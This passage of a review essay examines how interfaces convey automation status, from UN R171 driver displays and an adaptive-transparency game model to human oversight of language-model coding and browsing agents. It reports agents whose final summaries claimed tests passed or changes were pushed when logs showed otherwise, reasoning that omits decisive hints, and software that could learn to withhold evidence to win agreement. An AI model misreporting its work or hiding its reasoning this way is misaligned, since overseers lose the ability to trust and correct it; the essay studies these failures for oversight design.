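- from assisted to automated driving.

Each change had a clear and an unclear version, and each person saw one version of each change. The clear versions gave a specific reason for the change, used colours consistently, and had sounds that matched the picture.

People rated the information in the clear versions as significantly easier to perceive and to understand. The researchers also asked whether the person still needed to steer, brake and pay attention after the change, and the answers did not clearly differ between the clear and unclear versions. People answered correctly more often after the change to manual driving, apparently because they assumed that a driver must always be ready. A short briefing on automated driving had not changed that assumption.

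So people can find a display clear without understanding their role any better. Even the unclear versions got positive comprehension ratings on average. This is a reason to doubt satisfaction surveys as a basis for approving an interface, although the evidence is limited to 23 people watching films.

The mistake these participants made is also the safer one. A driver who watches the road unnecessarily loses some free time, but one who wrongly thinks they can stop watching could crash. None of the three films showed a change from automated to assisted driving, where this more dangerous mistake is most likely, so the study can't show whether a clear display prevents it.

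Liu's team measured understanding more directly, using *functional transparency*, which combines how well people actually understand an interface with how long they need before they feel they understand it. Suppose drivers interpret two dashboards equally well, but need three seconds for one and 12 for the other. At 100 km/h, the car travels an extra 250 metres while the driver interprets the slower dashboard. A questionnaire given afterwards could easily miss this difference.

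Liu reports that the method showed significant differences between designs. The team also recorded brain activity, heart activity and skin conductance in a driving simulator to see whether these could measure the effort of understanding a display during use. Souman and colleagues object that the earlier version of the measure needs questions written for each interface and has no pass mark. Their own questionnaire has none either, so a regulator could use either method to compare two displays but not to decide whether one is good enough.

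Showing the system's limits in more detail has had mixed results. In a study by Kunze and colleagues that Liu cites, a display of the automation's uncertainty improved participants' situation awareness and led to safer takeovers, with more time to spare before a collision and gentler steering. But participants had to glance at the display more often, reported more mental demand, and said it made them uneasy. In another study, by Schraagen and colleagues, more transparency in a self-driving car's navigation system raised trust and acceptance but lowered situation awareness.

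### What UN vehicle rules require

Regulation 171 sets out what an assistance system must convey. In the original 2024 text, which has since been amended, the system must inform or warn the driver about:

- whether it is active or on stand-by;
- any manoeuvre under way, and any that it plans to start or wants the driver to confirm;
- any action the driver needs to take;
- a limit that it has reached or detects ahead;
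- failures it has detected.

The messages must be unambiguous and encourage the driver to understand their own tasks and responsibilities. The driver must also be able to tell the system's status apart from that of any automated driving system in the same car, which helps prevent a driver who is supervising from thinking they are a passenger. If the car starts a manoeuvre by itself, the interface should inform the driver at least three seconds ahead where possible.

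These rules cover who has control, what the driver must do and, where the system can tell, when that will change. They only partly cover the reasons. A limit or a failure may explain why assistance ends, but the list doesn't include the reason for a lane change, even though the system is allowed to propose one only if it has a justifiable reason.

The rules also assume that some drivers will stop paying attention whatever the display shows, so the car has to watch the driver too. Suppose a driver looks away at 100 km/h and ignores every warning. These are the latest times the regulation allows:

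| Time since looking away | Distance travelled | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 140 metres | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | 220 metres | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | 360 metres | Tell the driver to take control immediately |
| 18 seconds | 500 metres | Begin a response that brings the car to a safe stop |

Under the regulation's rules on disengagement, the dashboard doesn't count as somewhere a driver needs to look, so a driver who spends five seconds reading an explanation there is classed as disengaged. That rules out most of the explanations a ship's supervisor or a plant operator might get, and it makes the extra glances in the uncertainty study seem more serious. Explanations in a car have to be very short, spoken, or delayed until the journey is over. The regulation also acknowledges that the monitoring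 detects physical signs of disengagement and can't directly detect when a driver is watching the road but thinking about something else.

Regulators are considering more driving without hands on the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes an April 2026 proposal that would let cars withhold hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. A separate draft extends hands-off driving and manoeuvres the car starts itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed that draft's better driver monitoring but warned that the draft may bring assistance too close to automated driving. The concern is reasonable, because a hand on the wheel is a constant physical reminder of who is responsible. Without that reminder, the display has to do more to make the driver's responsibility clear.

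A UN forum adopted the first global rules for cars that do all the driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists the safety of interactions between the user and the driving system among the subjects of the draft rules. The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe) and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers will therefore probably have to supply much of the evidence that people understand their interfaces, which makes the lack of an agreed measure more important.

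### A display that adapts to the person

Designers can also keep the division of work fixed and let the machine change how much it discloses. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built software that does this based on estimates of a person's trust and workload.

They tested it in an online game. Players searched 15 buildings per mission, some of which contained gunmen, and chose light or heavy armour for each. Searching took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy. A player who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds to injury. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended an armour, but it was right only 70% of the time. The robot's report had three levels of transparency:

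- **Low:** whether it had found gunmen, and the recommendation.
- **Medium:** the same, plus a bar showing how much danger its sensor had registered.
- **High:** all of this, plus seven thermal images from inside the building.

The software models the player as a *partially observable Markov decision process*. In such a process, the situation changes step by step, partly in response to the software's actions, and the software has to infer the true state from clues. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The hidden state is the player's trust (high or low) and workload (high or low). The software infers it from whether the player agrees with the robot and how long they take to answer, and its action is to choose the transparency level. The model also accounts for what the robot recommends and whether its last recommendation was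 right.

Akash and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 196 players who had used all three levels. In the fitted model, a player with high trust agrees 98% of the time and one with low trust disagrees 99.7% of the time, so "trust" here means little more than readiness to agree. Responses take an average of 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3.0 seconds under high workload.

The reward is a penalty in seconds, which the software tries to keep small:

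penalty = w × search time + (1 − w) × response time

The weight w sets how much good decisions matter compared with quick ones. Suppose the robot recommends light armour, but its error rate implies a 30% chance of gunmen. A player who agrees spends 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, while one who insists on heavy armour spends 7. This is a reason for the software to reduce the player's trust.

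Suppose the player agreed last time, so trust is almost certainly high, but answered slowly enough that the software puts the chance of high workload at 60%. The probabilities that follow are invented. With the medium report, an overloaded player stays overloaded half the time, and a relaxed one becomes overloaded 30% of the time. The chance of high workload is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 42%, which gives an expected response time of 1.67 seconds. The table shows the results of similar calculations for the other reports.

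| Report | Chance that trust stays high | Search time (s) | Chance of high workload | Response time (s) | Penalty at w = 0.5 | Penalty at w = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 8.9 | 50% | 1.85 | 5.38 | 8.55 |
| Medium | 85% | 8.7 | 42% | 1.67 | **5.18** | 8.35 |
| High | 60% | 8.2 | 68% | 2.26 | 5.23 | **7.90** |

The software shows the sensor bar when speed and good decisions matter equally, and adds the thermal images when good decisions matter far more than speed.

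The real software also looks ahead, counting each later building about 6% less than the one before. An exact solution would take too long to compute in larger problems, so the software uses a shortcut called Q-MDP. For each combination of trust and workload, it calculates the long-run value of each report as if the player's state would become visible after the next step. It then averages these values, weighted by the current probability of each combination, and picks the report with the highest average. One drawback is that the software never chooses a report just to learn more about the player, because the shortcut assumes that the uncertainty will soon disappear by itself.

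Two further experiments, with 100 and 97 players after exclusions, compared the adaptive versions with fixed reports. Players made the best armour choices when they always saw the thermal images, but they responded slowly. With low and medium reports, they responded faster but chose worse. With the adaptive versions, choice quality and response time both fell between those for low and high transparency, and a larger w moved the results closer to those for constant high transparency. With w = 0.91, players chose better than with the medium report but took longer.

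The software therefore let designers adjust the balance between accuracy and speed, which is useful, but it did not beat the fixed reports on both at once. The experiments also did not include a version that mixed the three reports at random, so they don't show how much of the result came from estimating trust and workload and how much came from showing the images some of the time.

Another weakness of the penalty is that the software can represent more or less trust, but not appropriate reliance. Following this robot every time takes eight seconds per building on average, and ignoring it and always wearing heavy armour takes seven. A player who could tell good advice from bad would need only five. Thermal images are valuable mainly because they help the player do this, but in the model a report affects search time only by making the player more or less inclined to agree with the robot. The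 software therefore probably undervalues the images.

Akash and colleagues also found that the low-transparency report was sometimes the best way to keep trust high. If designers rewarded the software for acceptance instead of search time, it could learn to withhold evidence that would make people disagree with it.

### Does a changing display cost predictability?

On a fixed display, an unlit warning light means there is nothing to warn about. If software controls when the light appears, its absence could also mean that the software withheld the warning because the driver seemed too busy to see it.

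There is some evidence for this worry. The adaptive reports in the armour game sometimes changed quickly from one building to the next, but the model was based on data from players whose report stayed the same for a whole mission. Akash and colleagues accept that the changes may have affected trust and workload in ways the model does not include. The US Army aviators understood the situation better when they switched tasks themselves than when the system switched them, and people may lose track of a changing display in the same way.

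However, the players' results did not fall sharply when their reports kept changing. People were also almost as aware with the rescue robot that stopped repeating its reasons as with the one that always gave them. A fixed display also suits some people badly. Liu cites findings that drivers who trust the automation want less information, and that novices are less keen on extra information than experienced users are.

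None of these studies tested predictability directly. A researcher could do so by letting people get used to either an adaptive or a fixed display, then causing a failure and comparing how long each group took to find the relevant information. Until someone runs that experiment in a car, it seems sensible to adapt only part of the screen. Who has control, what the person must do and how long they have should always appear in the same place and form. Reasons and forecasts could appear only some of the time, since a driver who misses one still knows who is responsible for braking.

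## What does this mean for software agents built on language models?

A car's display can keep the most important facts in one place because the car always does the same job, whereas a software agent built on a language model may repair a program and then compare hotels. The model only generates text. The software around it turns some of that text into actions, which developers call *tool calls*, such as opening a file, running a command or clicking a button. The software then returns the result to the model, which generates the next step.

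### What these agents put on the screen

Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, writes and edits programs in a developer's files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code by default asked for approval before every command and file change. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several subscription plans to an automated check of each action. Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work.

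Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its screen shows the agent's text updates on one side and its live browser on the other (Mozannar, Bansal et al., 2025). The user can edit the plan before work starts, take over the browser at any time, and show or hide the actions under each step. The plan is a list of plain sentences. A small program would have been more flexible, but fewer users could have read it.

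Agents of this kind usually combine several of these elements:

| Element | What the person sees | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take | The model |
| Step list | Which steps are finished and which is under way | The model, which judges when a step is complete |
| Permission request | An action waiting for a yes or no | The surrounding software, for an action the model proposed |
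| Action log | Commands, file edits and clicks, in order | The surrounding software |
| Screenshot or live browser | The page the agent is working on | The surrounding software |
| File difference, or "diff" | The lines added to and removed from each file | The surrounding software |
| Reasoning | Text the model generated before acting, or a summary of it | The model |
| Final summary | What the agent did and what resulted | The model |

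People use these elements unevenly. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits and standing instructions beforehand, planned with the agent, and reviewed its work afterwards. They rarely watched it work, and most never deliberately read its reasoning.

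This was partly because they cut large tasks into small ones, which the agent finished quickly, leaving little to watch. When they did notice trouble during a run, the clue was often indirect, such as an unusually long running time. Correcting the agent halfway was unreliable, and one developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. A live view of the reasoning is less useful if the person can't easily act on what they see.

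### What each role needs to see

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. To illustrate this, they give one agent the same request at each level, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

An *operator* does the research and asks the agent for search terms or a summary. A *collaborator* edits the agent's plan, assigns it the reading and does the data analysis. A *consultant* answers the agent's questions about which literature to explore but can't take over the work directly. An *approver* hears from the agent only when the agent is stuck or needs permission, for example when it reaches a login page. An *observer* receives a finished report and has no control except an emergency off-switch.

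The controls in this table come from Feng and colleagues. The last column follows from what each person has to do.

| Role | Controls | What the person needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Runs the whole job and calls the agent when needed | What the agent is offering to do and what that would change |
| Collaborator | Edits the plan and takes over any step | Who is doing which step, the current state of the shared work, and anything blocking the agent |
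| Consultant | Comments, pauses the agent and asks for changes | The open question, the options, and how much later work depends on the answer |
| Approver | Says yes or no, and chooses beforehand which actions need approval | The exact action, its target, the reason for it, and whether there is a way to undo it |
| Observer | Switches the agent off | Signs that the run has gone wrong, and what stopping now would leave half-finished |

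The consultant's needs are the hardest to meet with a standard screen, because they depend on what the agent asks. If the agent asks which of two databases to use, the consultant needs to know that changing databases later would mean rewriting most of the program. A list of completed steps doesn't contain that information. An observer doesn't need it, but should know that switching the agent off while it is moving customer records could leave half of them in each database.

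*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles to grade the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, and traces such schemes back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. The five roles have the same weakness as the ten levels, in that a person's formal role can differ from their real one. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and start "rubber stamping". Someone who clicks "yes" to every request is in practice an observer, but their display is designed for an approver, so it shows them one command at a time and not where the whole run is heading.

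### Changing code and spending money

Coding suits this kind of supervision unusually well. Developers normally keep earlier versions of their files, so they can reverse a bad change. The diff shows exactly what changed, and a test can check the program's behaviour without relying on the agent's explanation. A developer can therefore wait until the agent finishes before checking the result.

How closely developers check an agent's code depends on what the code is for. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on the developer to know how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. For the prototype, the developer may only need to see a working screen.

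These checks have gaps. Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but the agent may have written the tests too, and the same misunderstanding can end up in both. Developers also complained that they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something unrelated. A diff against the last version they reviewed, instead of the original, would shorten the review.

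Some actions on code are also hard to reverse, such as deleting files that have no saved copy. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls, of which 0.3% matched a pattern for irreversible commands. A typical session contained 59 actions, so if these commands were spread evenly, about one such session in six would include at least one. They probably cluster in fewer sessions, but a developer who uses an agent every day will still encounter them.

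A person has to check a purchase or a message before the agent acts. If an agent is about to email a price quotation to a customer, the approver needs to see the address, the full text, the attachment and the price. A summary afterwards would come too late to prevent a mistake, and no test can establish that the tone was right or that the customer was supposed to get a discount.

Magentic-UI's developers handle this by labelling each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent can scroll down a page freely but has to ask before it uploads a file. A click might open a menu or pay a bill, so a language model judges each possibly irreversible action. When 12 people tried the system, half thought the agent didn't need approval to add an item to a shopping basket. Several wanted to approve payments, emails or subscriptions. Four also wanted to be able to suggest an alternative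 instead of only answering "yes" or "no".

A single permission setting would be a poor fit for payments, deletions, passwords, permission changes and outgoing messages. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that they need different kinds of oversight, and that designers should explicitly assign one to each.

### Plans get more scrutiny than permission requests

The argument for planning together is that misunderstandings are easier to correct before the work starts. Mozannar and colleagues tested how much a person's help is worth by using a second language model to simulate the person. Working alone, the agent completed 30.3% of 162 tasks that involved browsing, reading files or running code. It completed 51.9% when the simulated user had a human-written plan for each task, and it asked for help in only 10% of tasks.

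The experiment is weak evidence about real users, though. In 18% of tasks, the agent had no answer and the simulated user answered in its place, so only part of the gain came from better plans and timely hints. A busy person may also skip some plans, whereas a language model reads every plan it receives. However, the 12 human participants often edited plans, mostly to add their own preferences.

Usage data suggest that people take plans more seriously than individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented but only 3% of its permission requests. One likely reason is that a plan concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does. Similarly, people caught wrong plans for unmanned vehicles when they had information the agent lacked. A plan also arrives once, at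 a natural pause, whereas permission requests can interrupt other work dozens of times.

Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

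The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic had a product decision to justify. But these limitations are unlikely to fully explain such a large failure, which is what one would expect when a rare dangerous request looks like the many safe ones before it. The experiment used only the ordinary request, so it doesn't show whether a better one would have helped. For instance, a request to delete files could state how many it would delete and whether copies exist.

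### Letting the agent run

People approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, it was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

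Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the data also fit less flattering explanations. Someone who approves each action can object at every request, so they have less need to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. And an interruption isn't always a caught mistake. 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

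The agent can also stop on its own to ask the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). These questions let the person make a decision when it matters, which a log can't do. But they depend on the model recognising that a choice is doubtful, so the agent won't ask when it is confident but wrong.

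Half of all turns in that study lasted less than about 45 seconds, short enough for someone to sit and watch, but uninterrupted runs are getting longer. Anthropic reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with the automated check than it did under the previous default. The person's main task then becomes catching up on what the agent did while they were away. In the Magentic-UI study, some participants found the summaries sufficient for this, while one said it was hard to catch up after missing the important moment.

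### Finding the mistake afterwards

A *trace* is the record of a run that the interface shows for review, usually a mix of actions, explanations, summaries and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

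In the first study, people used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. The correct answer was partly a matter of opinion, because ticket prices varied by day and those who noticed the problem wanted to calculate the cost in different ways.

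The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's process. A written answer with citations linked each statement to a screenshot. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family would bring no guests.

| Display | Wrong answers judged properly | Correct answers judged properly | Average time |
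|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative, and the participants' reasons are more informative. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent had approached the task sensibly. A flowchart can lead to this mistake because it can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the page. But people also struggled with the specification when they couldn't connect it to the process.

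The third study therefore linked a specification to the full trace and compared this display with the ordinary trace alone. Participants took 230 seconds on average to identify a wrong answer with the linked display and 271 with the trace alone. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the linked display and 35 with the trace alone. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting good answers.

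People who missed an error were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. There were only 11 such cases per display, so this difference is uncertain, but it has a plausible cause. The display put a green tick beside each completed requirement. The researchers wrote these annotations by hand from the agent's own trace, so requirements that the trace wrongly recorded as complete also got ticks, which made the agent's mistakes easier to believe.

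### When the agent writes its own account

The pilots of the China Airlines 747 could at least trust the position of the control wheel, because the autopilot moved it. An instrument can be faulty or badly designed, but it normally responds to the state of the machine. A language model, by contrast, generates its summary the same way it generates everything else, and nothing forces the summary to match what happened.

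Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared final summaries with the logs that the surrounding software kept. On average, a summary mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. A summary has to omit most actions, since one with 59 entries would be no better than the log. The truth of the statements it does include matters more.

They checked 99 statements by hand and found support in the log for 36. In one case, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, it reported sending its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no such command. The 36 isn't an accuracy rate for summaries in general, because they deliberately chose the sample to cover different kinds of verdict from an automated judge. The judge was also a language model, and it accepted 66 of the 99 statements, so having one model check another's summary doesn't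 easily solve the problem.

False reports appear in more than one data set. Tang and colleagues, whom Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite, list seven recurring failures in 20,574 coding sessions, including problems with progress reports.

When an agent did what it had planned, its summary also tended to resemble the log, but the further it departed from the plan, the more the summary resembled the plan instead. The measure is rough, because it reduces every step to one of six types of action and a typical summary contained only four statements. Some of the developers in Dhanorkar's study treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent had done, but agents abandoned about 28% of their stated steps on average. A developer who checks the summary against the plan may find that they agree because the summary describes what the agent planned rather than what it did.

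A related problem is that the displayed reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, a property researchers call *faithfulness*. Papers on oversight, such as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), cite a result from Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), they gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model chooses B without the hint and D with it, the hint evidently made the difference, so faithful reasoning should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

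Both models date from early 2025, and the percentages may be different for current ones. Exam questions with planted hints are also very different from ordinary programming work. But the experiment shows that reasoning can look complete while leaving out what decided the answer. The reasoning is therefore more useful to a supervisor as a warning than as reassurance. A mention of deleting a database is good reason to stop the agent, but the absence of anything alarming is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe to continue.

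Users may not see the agent's original reasoning. Only 11.5% of the sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data included any reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the software had stored a summary.

### Records the agent did not write

The obvious remedy is to give people the log, the diff and the screenshots, which the surrounding software produces. These are better evidence of what happened. But a log is tedious to read, and it doesn't show why the agent chose an action or what it failed to do, such as scroll down to the recipes it was supposed to collect. An agent with wide access to a computer might also be able to alter a log stored there, so the software should keep the log out of the agent's reach.

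Something that looks like a log can also contain the agent's own descriptions. One of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants read in the trace that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed two.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing the plan, the log and the summary together, and treating statements about actions differently from statements about results. The interface can link "I edited the login page" to the edit, but it has to link "The login page works" to whatever checked it. If nothing did, the interface can mark the statement as unchecked. Results can also go out of date. If the agent ran the tests at 2:00 and edited two more files at 2:10, "all tests pass" was true when the tests finished but may be false by the time the person reads it.

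Decisions nobody asked about are the hardest to flag. For example, the aquarium agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitors can find both the consequential choices an agent never told the user about and the evidence for them. These choices include assumptions the agent made to fill gaps in the request and departures from its instructions. A short list of them would probably help a reviewer more than a longer account of the agent's steps.

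### How far the control-room findings carry over

Findings about people in control rooms seem likely to hold for people supervising software agents. The testers who stopped noticing dangerous commands resemble Bainbridge's operators, who couldn't keep watching a display where little happened. A person can also follow every step on a coding agent's list without noticing that the program is getting worse, much as the nuclear crews who had a detailed display of an automated agent detected fewer problems in the plant.

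Findings about particular displays are less likely to transfer. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* questions whether results on the signals that self-driving cars give to pedestrians would apply even to household robots, and software agents are less like cars than those robots are. The designers of the ship display could study one job and add their information to a radar picture that navigators already knew, but the developer of a general agent doesn't know what the next user will ask for. The specification display avoids this problem by listing requirements for each task. In a finished product, though, a model would have to write that list, so the person would again be relying on generated text.

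The users are different too. Licensed operators train for years on one plant, whereas several people who tried Magentic-UI gave it requests just to find out whether it could handle them.

Software agents are easier to supervise in one respect: a coding agent can wait overnight for an answer, whereas a pilot can't pause the aircraft to read an explanation. This allows longer explanations and proper comparisons of alternatives in principle, but in practice they are limited by how much time people are willing to spend. One participant in the Magentic-UI study thought that watching the agent throughout "defeats the whole purpose" of having one.

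The results on approving proposals need the most caution, because the reasoning that Mercado and colleagues displayed was always accurate. A language model might choose a plan for some other reason and then list constraints afterward, in which case the list can be complete and sensible even though the plan is wrong.

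## When is it better to divide the work differently than to show more?

It is better to divide the work differently when a person couldn't do the job even with the right information. For example, if an agent makes 100 decisions an hour and a person needs a minute to judge each one, the person can check at most 60 of them, however clearly the screen presents them.

Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026) argue in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* that supervising autonomous AI normally exceeds human capabilities, because people can't follow how the AI reaches its decisions and also have so little to do that they become complacent and lose their skills. An explanation may help them follow the decisions, but it leaves their role just as passive. Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) add in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* that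 supervision gets harder as AI improves, because a strong language model's false statements are subtler than a weak model's, which are often obvious.

As a general rule, this is too strong. People who approved plans for unmanned vehicles caught more mistakes with a fuller display, so supervision is sometimes possible and information sometimes helps. But the argument does describe some real failures. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, use a list of four conditions for effective oversight, which they take from Sterz and colleagues. The cases in the table come from the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, monitors how EU institutions handle personal data.)

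| What the overseer needs | A case where it was missing | Would more information have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Some managers at Polish job centres discouraged or banned advisers from overriding an algorithm that sorted job seekers | No |
| Knowledge | Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX knew too little about MCAS | Yes, together with training |
| Fitness for the task, such as being alert | The safety driver of an Uber test car was reportedly watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018 | Not unless it made the driver look up |
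| Suitable intentions | Targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme put the number of welfare debt notices ahead of their accuracy | No |

More information can even make decisions worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, some of them with advice from a machine learning system. When wrong advice came with an easily understood explanation, their choices became significantly less accurate.

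Before adding to a display, designers can ask whether the person would succeed with a perfect one. If not, they have to change the person's job.

### Designing the role before the screen

In Zinsli and colleagues' method, designers divide the work before they design the interface. They first study how people do the work now, then list what an AI could do and describe the job each option would leave for the person. They revise the division until a person can do that job. Two of the tests are whether the person regularly uses the knowledge the job requires and whether they keep gaining experience they can learn from.

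One fictitious example is a heating and ventilation company that wants help preparing quotations. An AI could analyse the data for each project and set the system requirements, leaving an engineer to check them. But an engineer who no longer analyses projects would lose the knowledge needed to check the requirements and plan the system afterwards. In the final design, the engineer does the analysis without AI. To plan the system, the engineer proposes several options and predicts how well each would work, and the AI lists evidence for and against each prediction.

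This protects the engineer's skills, but the company loses the time automated analysis would have saved, and slow quotations were part of its original problem.

### Splitting an agent into parts people can follow

Dettling and colleagues propose replacing one large agent with many small ones and letting a person direct them. They call each small agent an *interpretable primitive*, a term from Wahde and Virgolin's *The five Is* (2021), a paper about conversational AI. In that paper's main example, a program answers the question "Which is the second largest city in France?" in four steps:

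1. Find all the cities in France.
2. Sort them by population, in ascending order.
3. Take the second item on the list.
4. Read out its name.

Anyone can check these steps, and they contain a mistake. Ascending order puts the smallest city first, so the program would name the second smallest city in France. With an opaque model, people would see only the wrong answer, not the step that caused it. But people can also miss a mistake in a clear process. The same mistake appears again in the paper's sample explanation and in its sample dialogue for teaching the program.

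Dettling and colleagues want to use primitives in control rooms for railways, electricity grids and air traffic. The person would set goals and priorities and decide which primitives to use, and each primitive would carry out its own narrow task. Designers find suitable primitives in three steps:

1. They interview or observe people doing the work, and record their tasks and goals.
2. They arrange the results as a *hierarchical task analysis*, which breaks an overall goal down into smaller goals, tasks and subtasks.
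3. Starting with the smallest subtasks, they rate each one as low, medium or high on three criteria. If a subtask falls short, they move up a level and try again, until they reach a unit that rates highly on all three.

The criteria are:

- **Clarity of purpose:** someone who knows the context can tell from the unit's name what it acts on and how it serves the larger goal.
- **Process transparency:** the unit performs one recognisable kind of action, such as comparing or classifying, on inputs that people can list. They can follow how it reached its result without understanding the AI's internal workings.
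- **Granularity:** the unit has a clear start and end, combines with other units without hidden side effects, and doesn't overload the person. A unit that is too large brings back the black box, and units that are too small become unmanageable.

On a railway, "select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor unit of work because it combines several actions and trade-offs. A better unit is "identify the trains that a disruption affects at a given place and time." The rule for identifying them is to include every train whose planned route crosses the blocked section during that period.

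Suppose a section of track closes from 10:00 to 11:00. The unit works from the published timetable, so it lists a train due at 10:20 but leaves out one due at 9:50. A dispatcher who knows that the 9:50 is running 15 minutes late can see that the rule has missed it. The same omission would be much harder to spot in a finished plan for the whole network.

Moving up a level to find a unit helps when a subtask is only a fragment of an action, but not when it is already too complicated, because the tasks above it are larger. Tasks this complicated presumably stay with the dispatcher. Choosing the rerouting strategy is probably one of them, so the dispatcher keeps the hardest part of the job. This makes the role active but limits how much the AI can help.

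Nobody has yet tested the method, and Dettling and colleagues have not built any primitives. They plan to evaluate them in an EU research project called AI4REALNET. The project's report up to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, describes simulators for all three domains and an evaluation plan with 12 scenarios, but no test of primitives. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from the nuclear experiments, where transparency helped crews with component-level automation but not with an agent that ran whole procedures. That is a reason to try smaller units, although those crews never had to direct a collection of them.

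### Choosing what to automate and what to show

For jobs made up of separate decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky use a single calculation to choose both how to divide the work and what to show the person (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025, revised 2026). For each case, the designer can let the AI decide, or pass the case to a person and disclose all, some or none of the AI's estimate.

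- **θ** (theta) is the AI's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. It has to be *calibrated*, so that 70% of the statements it rates at 70% really are true.
- **F** describes how often the AI produces each estimate. A better AI produces more estimates close to 0 or 1.
- **x** is the probability that the display conveys to the person. If the display shows the exact estimate, x equals θ. If it shows only "uncertain" for a whole group of cases, x is the average for that group.
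- **V(x)** is the probability that the person decides correctly when the display conveys x.

An AI that decides alone picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best accuracy available at x is therefore

W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}

The designer looks for the disclosure rule with the highest average W. F limits the options, because a display can make the AI's estimates less precise by grouping them, but can't make them more precise.

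Blurring can help if precise estimates make people put in much less effort, but not if V is *convex*, meaning that the average of V at any two values of x is at least as high as V at their midpoint. The best policy is then to let the AI decide unless V(θ) is at least as large as both θ and 1 − θ, in which case the person sees the exact estimate and decides.

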